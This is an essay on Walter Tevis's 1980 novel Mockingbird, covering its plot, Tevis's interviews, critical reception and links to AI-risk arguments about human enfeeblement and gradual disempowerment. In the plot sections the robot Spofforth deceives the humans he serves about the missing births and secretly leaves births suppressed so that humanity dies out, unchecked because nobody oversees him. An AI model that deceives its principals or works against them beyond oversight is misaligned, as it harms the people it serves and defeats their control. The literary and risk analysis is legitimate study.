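# Walter Tevis's Mockingbird: a novel about humans who can no longer run their own world

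## The novel, its author and its story

*Mockingbird* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Walter Tevis (1928–1984). It takes place in a nearly empty New York of the twenty-fifth century, where robots operate whatever still works, almost everyone takes sedatives, hardly anyone can read, and births have all but stopped. Doubleday published it in January 1980. Shirley Williams, who profiled Tevis for the Louisville *Courier-Journal* that month, gave the length as 247 pages and the price as ten dollars, and dated the story a century later than most accounts do. Readers who knew Tevis knew him for *The Hustler* (1959), about a pool player, and *The Man Who Fell to Earth* (1963), about a visitor from another planet who takes to drink. *Mockingbird* was his third novel and his first in seventeen years.

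The book bears on two arguments that researchers now make about artificial intelligence. The first concerns *enfeeblement*, the loss of human skill, motivation and self-government that follows from leaving more and more tasks to machines. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, takes the idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in 2019 pictured people ending up as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". The second, *gradual disempowerment*, is that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

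Neither argument depends on a robot uprising, and Tevis's novel does not have one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda that treats enfeeblement as a risk in its own right, lists literacy among the abilities that societies should keep measuring so that somebody would notice a decline. In *Mockingbird*, literacy disappeared long ago, and the plot starts when one man learns to read.

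### The story

The novel opens at the top of the Empire State Building, where Robert Spofforth is trying to jump. Spofforth is the last of the Make Nines, the most advanced robots ever built, whose minds are edited copies of a single human mind. He has lived for centuries and wants to die, but his makers programmed him so that he cannot kill himself while there are still people for him to serve. He cannot make his body go over the edge, so he goes back down to work.

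His work does much to keep the city going. He is dean of faculties at what remains of New York University, and the review site Science Fiction Ruminations (2022) explains that he is also the last working Detector, a type of robot meant to police human behaviour. Much of a Detector's work is enforcing Privacy, the official rule against close contact, which forbids both reading and living together. People learn the rule early through slogans such as "Alone is best", and they routinely take sedative pills called sopors to stay calm. Even so, now and then somebody sees how things are and sets himself on fire.

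Paul Bentley, a teacher from Ohio, has taught himself to read using old teaching materials he found that matched written words with spoken ones. He may be the only person in the country who can read. He travels to New York to ask Spofforth for a post teaching others, but Spofforth turns him down because teaching reading is forbidden. Instead, Spofforth gives him a job in a university basement, watching silent films and reading their title cards (the printed lines of dialogue and narration between the shots) aloud into a recorder.

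The job changes Bentley a good deal. He grew up with the saying "Alone is best", but the people he watches on screen embrace and quarrel and, he notices, "seem to feel so much for one another". This makes him sad, and at first he does not know why. The novel takes its title from one of the cards: "Only the mockingbird sings at the edge of the woods." Bentley can read every word but cannot say what the line means, and he keeps thinking about it.

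Bentley meets Mary Lou Borne at the Bronx Zoo, where both the animals and the children are robots. She has been living there on sandwiches from a malfunctioning machine. She ran away from the centre that was supposed to condition her, and an older man who remembered pieces of the earlier world took her in and taught her that robots exist to obey people. So she stands up to a robot at the zoo, which shocks Bentley. She tells him that "the Detectors don't detect anymore", which is very nearly true.

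Bentley sees at once that Mary Lou is cleverer than he is. He teaches her to read, and she learns fast. She moves in with him, and they stop taking sopors and read whatever books they can find. She encourages him to write his life down, and what he writes makes up a large part of the novel. Having watched so many films, he decides that what he feels is love.

Spofforth, however, is the one Detector still doing his job. He has Bentley arrested for cohabitation and reading and sends him to prison, then takes Mary Lou into his own house. His mind still holds scraps of another person's memories, including some of domestic happiness, and he makes her act out a marriage with him. It does not work for either of them. Mary Lou is pregnant with Bentley's child, and Spofforth does not want the child, because every new human being is one more person to serve and so one more reason why he cannot die.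 He presses her to give up the baby, but she refuses. Tevis does not reveal until late in the book how closely Spofforth's wish to die is connected to the missing births.

Bentley meanwhile does forced labour, some of it in a shoe factory. Prison is harsher than anything he has known, but in a way it is good for him, since he has to get by without pills or machines to look after him. He also finds more books there. He escapes and begins the long journey home through a country of abandoned places and broken equipment. For a time he stays with a religious community in an old shopping mall, where a woman named Annabel works hard to provide for everybody and gets no thanks. By the time he reaches New York he can take care of himself, which very few people in the novel can.

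Bentley finds Mary Lou there with their daughter, Jane. Spofforth then goes up the Empire State Building again, this time with Bentley and Mary Lou, who help him end his life, which he could not do alone. The couple plan to leave the city with Jane and take with them what they have learned from reading. The last page is about the robot. Sallis (2000), in *Books*, a review column for *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, describes him falling "lovingly" towards the ruined streets, his metal brain full of joy.

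### What Tevis drew on

Tevis talked about where all this came from in October 1981, when Richard Wolinsky, Lawrence Davidson and Richard Lupoff interviewed him for *Probabilities*, a programme on the Berkeley radio station KPFA. According to KPFA's *The Probabilities Archive*, they recorded the interview in the stairwell of Cody's bookshop because the office they had meant to use was locked. The magazine *Brick* printed it in issue 72 (2003) as *An Interview with Walter Tevis*.

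When Davidson said that the novel paints a bleak picture of literacy, Tevis replied that it came from "twenty-five years of being an English teacher". He had taught in small-town high schools in Kentucky and then, until 1978, at Ohio University. In his view, Americans did not read books in 1949, when he started teaching, and still did not in 1981. Television had made things worse, but people had filled their lives with other garbage before it. He thought that *Mockingbird* weakens in places into an attack on television and the modern world, and he used the word "weaken" because he was not sure he believed all of it. He did believe that "it is very bad for people to find substitutes for living their lives".

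That is a better guide to the book than its complaints about television. A film can be a substitute for living as easily as a pill can, but Bentley's films lead him towards Mary Lou, while the pills had kept him away from everybody. The reviewer at Science Fiction Ruminations found it odd that old media enrich people in the novel while newer media ruin them, and it would be odd if media were the novel's subject.

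Tevis did no research for the novel. While writing it, he was tempted to watch silent films for material, but decided that this would only be an excuse to avoid writing. This may be why the same reviewer, who recognised *Speedy* (1928) from a horse in a hat, could not identify some of the other films and suspected that not all of them exist. Tevis could well have invented the card about the mockingbird.

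Tevis deliberately began his novel about the decline of human beings with the feelings of a machine. In the opening scene, the robot Spofforth tries to commit suicide and fails. Lupoff told Tevis that he had enjoyed the scene as black humour, and Tevis was pleased but had not thought of it that way. He had drawn on his own suicide attempts ("I had a couple of them") and wanted a parallel between Spofforth and King Kong, who had moved him greatly when he was five or six. Later, probably on reading *Frankenstein*, he worked out that the nonhuman character in such stories carries an enormous emotional charge, especially when the people around him are stick figures. He thought the same of HAL, the computer in *2001*.

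The staging of the novel's opening and ending comes from Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The Scarlet Letter*, which Tevis described as beginning and ending with Hester Prynne on a scaffold in the centre of town. Spofforth likewise stands in a high and public place at the beginning and end of *Mockingbird*. Tevis noted that the whole town turns out for Hester, while "nobody's there to look at Spofforth", although two people are there at the end.

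Lupoff also asked about the book's politics. He saw in it a peculiar kind of tyranny that coaxes people into going along, without club or whip. "And nobody much is doing it," Tevis answered. He said that the United States government, when it appears at all, is a silly voice from a computer, and that people in the novel could do whatever they liked, but none of them knows it. He then corrected himself, since Bentley does get locked up, and explained that he had to put an incarceration episode in each of his books. Tevis seems to have included the prison, the plainest coercion in *Mockingbird*, at least as much out of this habit as from any idea of how such a society would hold together.

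Tevis, though, saw the book as mainly about drink. He told Wolinsky and colleagues that *The Man Who Fell to Earth* was about his becoming an alcoholic and *Mockingbird* was about coming out of it, adding, "At least, for me it is."

As a boy with a rheumatic heart, Tevis spent a year in a convalescent home in California while his family moved to Kentucky without him. The staff gave him phenobarbital, a sedative, every day, and The Nation's *The Walter Tevis Renaissance* reports that he blamed his later drinking on it. The sopors in *Mockingbird* seem to draw on that year, although Tevis did not make the connection in the radio interview. When the film of *The Hustler* came out in 1961, he took the money to Mexico, where, he told Williams, gin cost eighty cents a litre and he stayed drunk for eight months. He sobered up to write his second novel and then drank again. He said he could never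 write after even one drink. According to Sallis, he gave up alcohol in 1975 and moved to New York three years later to write, after thirteen years in Ohio in which he wrote little or nothing.

Read this way, the plot is about two people who stop taking a drug that everyone around them takes, and who get back curiosity and each other, along with a good deal of pain. Sallis extends the parable to the setting, calling the novel's darkening cities and spent populations "the landscape of their author's own post-alcoholic mind". Bentley is not the only self-portrait. Tevis said that his sense of "not really being human", which he had put into the alien of his earlier book, was to some extent in *Mockingbird* too. The obvious place to look for it is Spofforth, who shares Tevis's wish to die. Readers should therefore be careful about treating the novel as a forecast, since Tevis started from his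 own experience of being sedated and passive and imagined a whole society in that condition, rather than starting from a theory of what machines would do.

Tevis did not usually plan his endings, and he thought his books tended to finish uncertainly, but he said that "*Mockingbird* ends up deliberately hopeful." The hope is small in scale, resting on a couple who leave a dying city with one baby and some books. Tevis wanted it there because he felt hopeful himself, much more so than he used to. He told his interviewers that he now liked the fact that the grass was green, which he once had not.

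## How people in the novel lose skill, control and children

By the time Bentley learns to read, people have been passing their work to machines for more than two centuries. In prison he finds a repair manual dated 2135, whose diagrams show simple robots that work in fields and keep records. Tevis's account of Spofforth's life describes how factories then built cleverer series, up to the Make Sevens and Make Eights, which took over more and more of government, education, medicine, law, planning and manufacturing. These robots have synthetic brains and no feelings. They did not take the work by force, and the one human witness Tevis provides is glad that people no longer do it.

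That witness is Arthur, an old sweeper at the Ohio boarding school where Spofforth trains in his first year. A Make Seven already runs the school. Arthur tells Spofforth that robots are going to run everything because people can no longer do anything for themselves. He despises the students and would hate to see them take over, so he is pleased that somebody clever will be around. His judgement of the students seems fair, but the school produces such students on purpose, and each graduating class strengthens the case for robots.

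Spofforth goes on to plan the distribution of synthetic dairy products in Akron and oversee the last few thousand private cars. He also runs the company that makes thought buses, driverless vehicles that read a passenger's mind to find out where to go. After that he directs population control. He becomes a dean only because the computer that had been running New York University breaks down, and Tevis mentions no human candidate for the job.

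People still hold official titles. The mayor of New York is a small man asleep in a chair behind a counter. When Spofforth wants the population records, the mayor has to ask a computer where they are, and learns that they are upstairs. But he knows Spofforth as the robot who tells the city council what water pressure to maintain and when to buy tyres for the buses.

Two university officials also lack basic skills. On the morning after Spofforth's failed attempt to die, Carpenter, the provost, and Perry, the dean of studies, tell him that a man has telephoned twice about a summer course. Perry could not make out what the man wanted to teach. He turns to Carpenter for the word, and Carpenter says "reading" as if asking a question. Spofforth asks whether they recorded the conversation, and they admit that they forgot. Perry then mentions three student suicides as routine business and reports,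 with some satisfaction, that the robots cannot find the plans for closing a wing of the university. Spofforth has a recording of the plans in his drawer. He gives it to Perry and tells him to put it into a Make Seven, which will know what to do.

Perry and Carpenter carry messages between machines, a job that they do badly and that doesn't require them to understand anything. They have lost both the ability to read and any idea of what reading is, so they cannot tell that this call matters more than any other and have no reason to record it. Spofforth cannot read either, but he knows what reading is and sits up as soon as he hears it mentioned.

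Lower in society, work is mostly a pretence. Mary Lou tells Bentley that somebody has to switch robots off so that people can have any paid work, and he reflects that everyone knows this but nobody mentions it. In the prison shoe factory, fourteen inspectors stand beside an automatic production line. Each must pick up every fourteenth shoe, but Bentley soon finds that he doesn't have to look at it.

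### Schools that teach people not to ask

Reading was dying out before the robots were clever enough to discourage it. Behind the kitchen wall of Spofforth's apartment, Mary Lou finds copies of a memoir that a former tenant had nailed up as insulation. Its author, Alfred Fain, was a television writer born in 2137. Reading was optional when he was a boy, and his reading class in St Louis had seventeen pupils in a school of thousands. He later worked with a director who had to film a girl throwing a book but did not know what a book was. The director used a glass ashtray instead and won a prize for the programme. A friend in publishing told Fain that the average book had about eighty readers.

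Mary Lou also has the last book that Random House published, dated 2189, in which the firm blames its closure partly on schools that had abolished their reading programmes. She asks Spofforth why people stopped reading. He thinks that most were too lazy and only wanted distraction. She is not convinced, because somebody made the effort to scratch an insult to writing into the hard paint of the basement wall, and she sees hatred in that. Tevis lets both explanations stand, and neither depends on robots.

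By Bentley's childhood, the state boarding schools teach very little. Children learn to count to ten, mainly because things in the shops have eight different prices. On the nineteenth day of his diary, Bentley calls nineteen "the highest number I can ever remember using". He keeps seeing the number 1918 in old films and wonders whether a war once lasted 1,918 days. People reckon time in colours (a "yellow" is half a year), and when Mary Lou asks what year it is, Spofforth tells her that the year has no number. Without dates or history, Bentley has no way to find out that life was ever different. Mary Lou is astonished to hear that there was a time before television.

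The schools do teach students thoroughly how to drop a thought, using easily remembered maxims such as "When in doubt, forget it" and "Don't ask—relax." Bentley's discovery about babies shows how well these maxims work. He has been visiting the zoo for over a month, has begun to suspect that the five children there are robots, and has even wondered where the real children are. He gets no further until he sees a film in which an old woman holds up an infant and the title card reads "Ellen's baby has the croup!" The word "baby" makes him realise that he has not seen a real one for longer than he can reckon, and he writes, "Where have the babies gone?" He immediately remembers being taught not to ask, but he cannot relax, so he puts the diary aside and takes some sopors.

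Bentley reaches adulthood without noticing the absence of children because he never had younger ones around him to miss. His class were the youngest children at their school, and machines pulled down each set of buildings after they had moved on to the next. He notices the absence only after reading gives him something to look for.

### Pills and Privacy

People still get angry, but they calm themselves with pills called sopors. In a hamburger restaurant on Fifth Avenue, Bentley queues behind a man whose orange credit card marks him as important. The man wants fried potatoes, but the robot at the counter will sell them only with one particular dish, and the machine that makes that dish is broken. He seems about to shout, then swallows three sopors, grows calm and orders toast. Without complaints, nobody has a reason to mend the machine.

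Privacy weakens sympathy in a similar way. In the same restaurant Bentley sees three old people burning themselves to death. He thinks of throwing his tea over them, but their Privacy forbids it, so he watches while two robots come out of the kitchen, apparently to keep the fire from spreading. Outside he tells a stranger that he does not understand. The man frowns, shrugs and closes his eyes, as schools teach people to do when someone bothers them. Bentley then realizes that he is crying in public, and he is ashamed.

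Tevis complained to Wolinsky and colleagues about "substitutes" for living, and the novel's neatest example is the thought bus. Spofforth tells Mary Lou that the first models transmitted thoughts as well as receiving them, sending music and pleasant thoughts into passengers' heads. Passengers enjoyed the free service and would not get off, so later models only receive. Mary Lou says that she would have got off, and Spofforth agrees that she is different. The story is funny, but it is also the book's clearest account of how people could give up their lives without anyone making them do it.

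### Machines that nobody can mend

All this might have gone on indefinitely if the machines had kept working. When Spofforth directed population control, he spent his days at the top of a thirty-two-storey building with ageing computers that took a daily census and adjusted human fertility. The computers were always breaking down, and no living person knew how to repair them, because people had let that knowledge go while machines did the work. Nobody had programmed any robot to understand them either.

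Most of the other faults are sillier. For years nobody in St Louis had pockets, until Spofforth, who was briefly mayor there, pulled a dead cat out of the machine that made them. When he takes Bentley to court, the robot clerk tells him that Central Park has had no repair crew for sixty yellows, or thirty years. Spofforth orders it to telephone for one, but the telephone is out of order. The thought buses are an exception because their makers designed them to spread the wear on their parts, so they need no spares or mechanics.

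Spofforth largely keeps New York going through a daily walk. At two o'clock each afternoon he checks whether the food shops are stocked and the drains are clear. He will order a pair of trousers just to test the machine that sews them, and he mends what he can. He does this because he hates to see machinery run badly and, thinking of himself as a machine, feels responsible for it, not because he is concerned for people. He would like another hundred Make Nines to be made to look after the other cities, provided that they could not feel and could die.

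### Spofforth and the missing children

The engineers who made the Make Nines began with a recording of the brain of Paisley, a brilliant and melancholy engineer of forty-three. They erased his memories and as much of his personality as they could without harming the functions they considered useful. Some old dreams and longings stayed because nobody could cut them out cleanly. Spofforth whistles because Paisley could play the piano. He also remembers part of a line of verse with the noun missing. The line is plainly the opening of Robert Frost's "Stopping by Woods on a Snowy Evening", and the missing noun is "woods", which is also the last word on Bentley's title card about the mockingbird.

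A hundred Make Nines received copies of this mind, and they began to kill themselves. Some melted their brains with welding equipment, others swallowed corrosives, and a few went mad first. The engineers therefore altered Spofforth, the last of the series, so that his legs lock when he reaches the edge of a roof. He still wants to die, but only a human being can end his life. The engineers also gave him a body that stops ageing at thirty, and he forgets nothing. His misery began in his first year, when he fell in love with a student in a red coat who told him, obscenely, to go away because he was a robot. Long after her death, he searches five shops for a red coat with a black velvet collar and gives it to Mary Lou.

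Mary Lou asks this robot why there are no babies, and his answer changes. At first he says he knows only that it has something to do with the population equipment. Some days later he says that a computer decided to reduce the population for one year, so a contraceptive was added to the drugs that everybody takes. Then something went wrong, and nobody ever reversed the change. That was about thirty years ago. Mary Lou can conceive because she has given up pills and marijuana, which make her sick. When she asks whether he could fix the fault, he says that perhaps he could, but he is not programmed for repairs. She asks whether robots can lie, and he does not answer.

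Readers have good reasons to distrust Spofforth even before the later chapters. He used to run population control, so he should not need to look the matter up, and his excuse about repairs is false. The previous summer, on one of his walks, he had also gone to the government's records office, where a computer gave him a world population of 19,430,769, with a little over two million in North America. When he asked, he learned that Mary Lou was the only woman on the continent with no record of sterilisation or birth control. The computer offered to call Peking and ask about China, but he declined because he did not want to think about it.

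The later chapters show that Spofforth could have restored births but has chosen not to, because he is waiting for the people he has to serve to die out. Whatever first went wrong with the machinery, he has left it that way. Summaries that blame a broken computer repeat the story he tells Mary Lou, and those that blame him alone leave out the earlier fall in population. One of Bentley's prison books begins by stating that the world's population fell by half in the first thirty years of the twenty-first century, long before anybody built a Make Nine. People were already having fewer children when Spofforth took away their chance to change their minds, so Kirkus Reviews had some reason to include "zero population growth" among the human vices that the novel attacks.

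He could do so because nobody was watching. To find out, someone would have had to know that babies were missing, be able to read or question the records, and care enough to keep asking. The schools and the pills had left almost nobody like that. Mary Lou herself is alive because of a mistake. The records list her as a candidate for "extinction" at birth, but it was never carried out, for unknown reasons.

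### Whether anybody is in charge

Tevis's remark that "nobody much is doing it" fits most of this and, less obviously, the courtroom. When Spofforth brings Bentley in, the robot judge is switched off, with yellow dust in the creases of its face and an old cobweb running from its arm to its chin. Spofforth has the clerk sponge the judge down, then calls the court to order himself. The judge has to ask what reading is and looks it up in the archives, which define it as a secret sharing of ideas and feelings and an offence against Privacy. By Spofforth's count, only six or seven other Detectors are left in North America. The court tries Bentley only because Spofforth, himself a robot, wants to live with Mary Lou.

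The laws in the novel are enforced. Bentley has to give his name and address with his hand in a device that will cut off a finger for each lie. He gets six years in prison, the first two with forced labour. The prisoners wear metal wristbands that will burn their hands if they leave without permission. There are about fifty prisoners in his building, and his friend Belasco has spent half his life in prison for stealing credit cards. As a boy, Bentley knew another pupil who drew beautifully and once left some drawings on his desk. A few days later the boy was gone, and nobody spoke of him again.

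This order was imposed at least partly by force, but it now continues mostly out of habit. Mary Lou complains to Bentley that "they" keep everybody ignorant, and he is not sure who "they" are. The novel doesn't name anyone responsible for the illiteracy and the sedation, but it does blame the lack of births on Spofforth, the robot Bentley works for. Tevis's "much" is therefore an important word, because one determined robot can decide what happens to everyone when nobody is in charge.

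### Reading as a way back

Spofforth starts Bentley's recovery, probably without meaning to, by suggesting that he talk into a recorder each evening about his day. This makes Bentley look for things to report. He finds this hard ("Noticing and thinking are sometimes a strain and a bafflement") and wonders whether the people who designed his world knew this when they made recorders so difficult to get. Then he starts copying the recordings out by hand. His hand hurts, so he takes painkillers, and he discovers that whole sentences no longer make sense to him. He now has evidence for his suspicion that drugs do this, and he soon goes without them.

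Mary Lou has developed a similar practice without knowing how to read. She goes over events from her past one at a time until she knows them by heart, and calls this memorising her life. She tells Bentley that it gives her a sense of one thing coming after another, and of change. Reading extends that sense beyond her own life. The first books they find are all about chess and mean nothing to them, but she wants to read every one. They learn the alphabet so they can use the dictionary. They take turns reciting the letters, and become lovers before they reach the end of the alphabet. Tevis closely links their learning to their attachment. Bentley thinks that if he had not learned to read, Mary Lou would only have frightened him.

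The change can be undone, though, which makes it more believable. In prison, Bentley has no books, no Mary Lou and nobody to talk to, and knowing how to read does not stop him from going back to sopors, marijuana and the television that fills one wall of his cell. By day 116 of the diary, he writes that he no longer thinks of Mary Lou at all and may forget how to read. On day 133, he notes where the prison keeps its synthetic petrol and that every prisoner carries a lighter.

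Three days later the computer fails to lock the cells, as it sometimes does, and Belasco visits Bentley. He tells Bentley that he has been looking like a robot, admits that he used to think about dying too, and offers him a cat. Bentley, already feeling better, asks for help getting into a boarded-up building where he has found a locked library. Belasco stamps on his own lighter and picks the lock with a stiff piece of wire from the wreckage. The library contains twelve books, including a Bible, a history of the United States and *Gone with the Wind*.

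Within about a month Bentley has again stopped taking sopors and is learning thirty or forty new words a day. He carries the smaller books in his jacket and reads them during his five-minute breaks at the shoe factory. The guards take no notice, and Bentley supposes that nobody programmed them to recognize reading.

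## What critics and scholars made of the book

When *Mockingbird* came out, most reviewers thought Tevis was a good storyteller, but they disagreed about whether the story was original and how preachy it was. Scholars began writing about the novel much later, and they have mostly asked what brings its society down and whether its hopeful ending is as kind as it looks.

### Originality and craft

Doubleday compared the book to *Brave New World* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The novelist Michael Bishop, reviewing it for *The Washington Post* in March 1980, found it engrossing and stressed its narrative power, but thought the comparison oversold it because Tevis was not breaking new ground in dystopian fiction. John Nicholson of the London *Times* also noticed the echoes of Orwell. He praised Tevis's storytelling and suggested that the book could reach people outside the usual science fiction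 audience.

Kirkus Reviews (1979), whose date is a year too early for the book, called the novel "skillful but awfully grumpy" and thought that Tevis needed more imagination and warmth to reach a broad, serious readership. The reviewer considered half of it better than average science fiction, but thought that Tevis's disgust with modern manners and his heavy allegory overwhelmed the good half. The reviewer's example is the first meeting of Bentley and Mary Lou, in the reptile house of the zoo, among robot snakes and a plastic fruit. The review is careless elsewhere (it calls Bentley "Bradley" and says he learns to read from silent films), but it is right that the allegory in this scene is heavy, since the two are obviously Adam and Eve.

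Tevis can be just as blunt when he explains things. He gives a numbered list of six causes of depopulation, from fears of overpopulation to "a widespread desire to avoid responsibilities". He had admitted this in his radio interview, so he and his critics mostly agreed about it.

Bill Carlin, writing in the British magazine *Vector* in June 1981, agreed that the plot was derivative but thought Tevis had the allegory under control. He found the novel readable and effective because of its sincerity and simple prose. Colin Greenland, in the journal *Foundation*, preferred *The Man Who Fell to Earth*. He found the plot of *Mockingbird* more formulaic and its ending too easy, though he accepted that Tevis was sincere in what he said about people, machines and responsibility.

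Bruce Gillespie was much harsher. In his magazine *SF Commentary* he called the novel "remarkably bad" and complained of how simple a book Tevis had made out of a future without literacy. The simplicity is partly justified because much of the story is the diary of Bentley, who is just learning to read. Geoff Willmetts, in SFcrowsnest's *Mockingbird by Walter Tevis (SF Masterworks) (book review)* (2022), puts Bentley's initial reading age at about an infant's. But Tevis uses much the same plain style in the chapters about Spofforth, who forgets nothing and has the mind of a brilliant engineer.

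On the charge that the book is derivative, Sallis argued in 2000 that Tevis wrote science fiction as though he were inventing it. He drew on the novelist Jonathan Lethem, who credited Tevis with "a sort of beautiful literary amnesia" in his introduction to the 1999 reissue. Tevis knew the genre, having loved science fiction as a teenager and sold stories to its magazines, but Sallis argued that he used its worn-out forms for fables about character. The French critic André-François Ruaud made a similar case in his essay *Une petite musique*, arguing that Tevis brought his three main characters to life by psychological and literary means within a science fiction frame.

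This defence works better for the characters than for the plot. Readers in 1980 already knew the forbidden love affair and the arrest from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and the man who reads in secret from *Fahrenheit 451*. They were much less likely to have read about a robot who lets humanity die out so that he can die too.

Other writers nominated *Mockingbird* for the Nebula Award for Best Novel of 1980, which the American science fiction writers' association (SFWA) gives each year. The book was a finalist, according to its page on SFWA's awards site, but lost to Gregory Benford's *Timescape*.

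### What brings the society down

John Hickman (2009), in *When Science Fiction Writers Used Fictional Drugs*, counts *Mockingbird* among seven twentieth-century "drug dystopias", novels in which an invented drug makes people docile or helps maintain a bad social order. Hickman compares sopors with the drug in *Brave New World*. The comparison helps explain the society in *Mockingbird*, where the pills keep people from complaining about broken machines and have also delivered the contraceptive.

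However, the pills do not explain why people stopped reading or gave their work to machines. *Mockingbird* also differs from *Brave New World* in a way that affects who is to blame. Huxley's rulers hand out the drug on purpose, and one of them can give reasons for it, whereas in *Mockingbird* the pills keep coming although hardly anybody is left who could say what they are for.

A second explanation comes from law. In *Science Fiction and the Law*, Contreras (2022), who teaches law at the University of Utah, listed fifty works that lawyers and policymakers ought to know, modeled on a list of legal novels that the law dean John Henry Wigmore published in 1908. Contreras included a work only if law was a significant part of its plot or background, so an incidental trial did not count. The dusty robot judge in *Mockingbird* would hardly be enough to qualify it, but the rule of Privacy shapes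 the whole plot.

Contreras files the novel under several headings, including personhood, dystopianism, and crime and punishment. Another is utopianism, which he uses for rules that aim to improve or perfect a society, often at the expense of individual freedom, and that usually end badly. This heading is a reminder that somebody may once have thought of Privacy as a benefit. In his reading, Tevis reverses the usual dystopian pattern, in which the state forces everyone into a collective. The people in *Mockingbird* instead live under compulsory introversion, and their society collapses because of it.

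Privacy explains better than the drugs do why Tevis's characters don't notice that there are no children. Sedated people who lived together could still gossip and notice this, but his characters have no one to compare notes with. Privacy even explains the ban on reading. But by Bentley's time hardly anyone enforces privacy, and people keep apart mainly out of habit. Solitude also doesn't explain how robots came to run the schools.

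Willmetts thinks it would be wrong to call the novel post-apocalyptic, because no war has taken place. People gradually passed control to robots, and the robots kept replacing them "purely by job requirements" because people no longer had the skills. Reading declined in the same gradual way, and Tevis gives no year in which the last ordinary reader died. Of the three explanations, this is the only one that accounts for why nobody can mend the machines, since each generation had less reason than the one before to learn how they worked.

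Willmetts's reading is weakest on Spofforth. It describes people as being replaced without design or revolution. That is true of their jobs, but the continued lack of children was deliberate, because Spofforth chose not to restore births.

Tevis seems to have seen the pills, the television and the loss of reading as parts of one condition. In Earl Ingersoll's *A Conversation with Walter Tevis* (*Extrapolation*, 1985), he connected all three with passivity and described Bentley's story as a movement towards activity. He also said he had used science fiction to write about spiritual life in the present, not to predict the future. That is probably why critics can find so many causes of humanity's decline in the book, none of which fully explains it.

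### Spofforth's death

Tevis gave Spofforth the body of a Black man, without genitals. Reviewers have tended to say little about his being Black. Kirkus Reviews mentions only that he is sexless, and Willmetts adds his colour as an afterthought.

In *Get Haunted*, an essay for *The Cincinnati Review* (2025), the fiction writer Jen Fawkes asks why readers identify with the robot Spofforth at all. She starts from defamiliarization, the Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky's term for making familiar things strange so that readers slow down and look at them. Tevis does this when he shows New York through a robot's eyes. Fawkes thinks that he does the opposite at the same time, presenting strange things in an ordinary way, which she calls "refamiliarization". A robot with a copied brain is a very strange character, but Spofforth has the ordinary trouble of having loved a woman who turned him down.

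Readers find themselves inside a being who is, in Fawkes's phrase, "us-but-not-us". She believes that this happens by instinct and produces the mixture of dread and pleasure that eighteenth-century philosophers called the sublime. She also compares the engineer's old longings, which Spofforth's makers could not remove, to the ancient fears and appetites that people cannot get rid of.

Fawkes explains well why Spofforth is so moving, which also helps explain why readers forgive him so much. A reader who has shared his misery for a whole novel is likely to be glad when he falls. In the SFWA page's description, there is "hope even for Spofforth", although he hopes only to stop existing.

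Liz Faber's *Robot Suicide* (2023) offers a less comforting reading of Spofforth's death. Faber considers it as a robot's suicide, but also in relation to voluntary euthanasia (killing someone at their own request) and eugenics (the attempt to improve a population by controlling who is born or who goes on living). Details of the plot support most parts of her objection.

One issue is whether Spofforth chooses death freely. His request to die would make the killing voluntary, but the engineers who bound him to serve people also gave him the mind that makes the request. His despair has much to do with how and why they made him. Nobody in the novel offers to release him from service or change his programming. His only options are to go on as he is or to die, and to die he needs the consent of two human beings.

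Faber connects the manufacture of Spofforth's body, its missing genitals and its Blackness with Tevis's use of King Kong, and argues that the novel marks him as other by both race and disability. Tevis loved King Kong and meant the parallel as sympathy, but that does not remove the film's racial meaning from the novel. Critics have long read the film as a story about race, in which a dark captive from a distant island wants a woman he cannot have and dies for it. Spofforth has a Black man's body built for service, keeps a woman who does not want him, and falls from the Empire State Building, as Kong does.

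The eugenics objection concerns who is left at the end of the novel. A fertile man and woman leave with their healthy baby to begin again, while Spofforth, who can never have children, is dead. His death is good for them because he was the one who wanted no more births, and Tevis presents it as a kindness to him as well. This is the most uncomfortable part of the objection, since people who have wanted to be rid of the disabled have often talked the same way, claiming that such lives are mostly suffering and that everyone would be better off, including the person who dies.

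The novel can be partly defended. Spofforth has sent Bentley to prison and kept Mary Lou in his house, and he is allowing the human race to die out. If anyone in the book practises eugenics, he does, along with the computers that listed Mary Lou for "extinction" at birth. She and Bentley have strong reasons to want him gone, but those reasons make his death more useful to them without making his choice any freer. Tevis also put his own suicide attempts into Spofforth, so he was hardly looking down on a life unlike his. But Tevis survived and came to enjoy being alive, and he gave that recovery to Bentley, while Spofforth never gets the chance. Greenland's complaint that the ending is too easy looks more serious after Faber's, because the robot's death is what makes it easy.

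### The revival after *The Queen's Gambit*

*Mockingbird* sold disappointingly at first, according to Sallis, who was already calling it a classic in 2000. Tevis became far more widely known in late 2020, when Netflix released its series based on *The Queen's Gambit*, his 1983 novel about a chess prodigy.

In January 2021 the novelists Silvia Moreno-Garcia and Lavie Tidhar included *Mockingbird* in a *Washington Post* discussion of science fiction and fantasy that had "fallen off the radar". Moreno-Garcia compared it loosely with *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *Fahrenheit 451* and *WALL-E*, the 2008 Pixar film in which people have lived for so long on a spaceship run by machines that they can barely stand. *WALL-E* may be the closest match, because its passengers are comfortable and most of the people in *Mockingbird* would say the same of themselves. Orwell's citizens, by contrast, live in fear,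 and Bradbury's firemen burn books that some people still want.

Writing about Tevis in the same newspaper the following month, Michael Dirda described the novel as an obliquely autobiographical parable of addiction, self-realization and literacy, which is close to what Tevis had said about it. Bishop, writing in the *Post* in 1980, had to compare it with Huxley and Orwell because the publisher had done so.

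Vintage bought the rights to Tevis's earlier books in 2021 and reissued *Mockingbird* in paperback the next year. In April 2022 Searchlight Pictures announced a film, to be directed by Alma Har'el, the director of *Honey Boy*, with J. Miles Dale among the producers. Four years later there was no sign of a release.

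## The novel beside present arguments about AI and human agency

Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, forty-five years after *Mockingbird*. The paper begins with two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems cannot run without people. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe them and pass them on. The paper puts more weight on the second reason, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society that could run without people.

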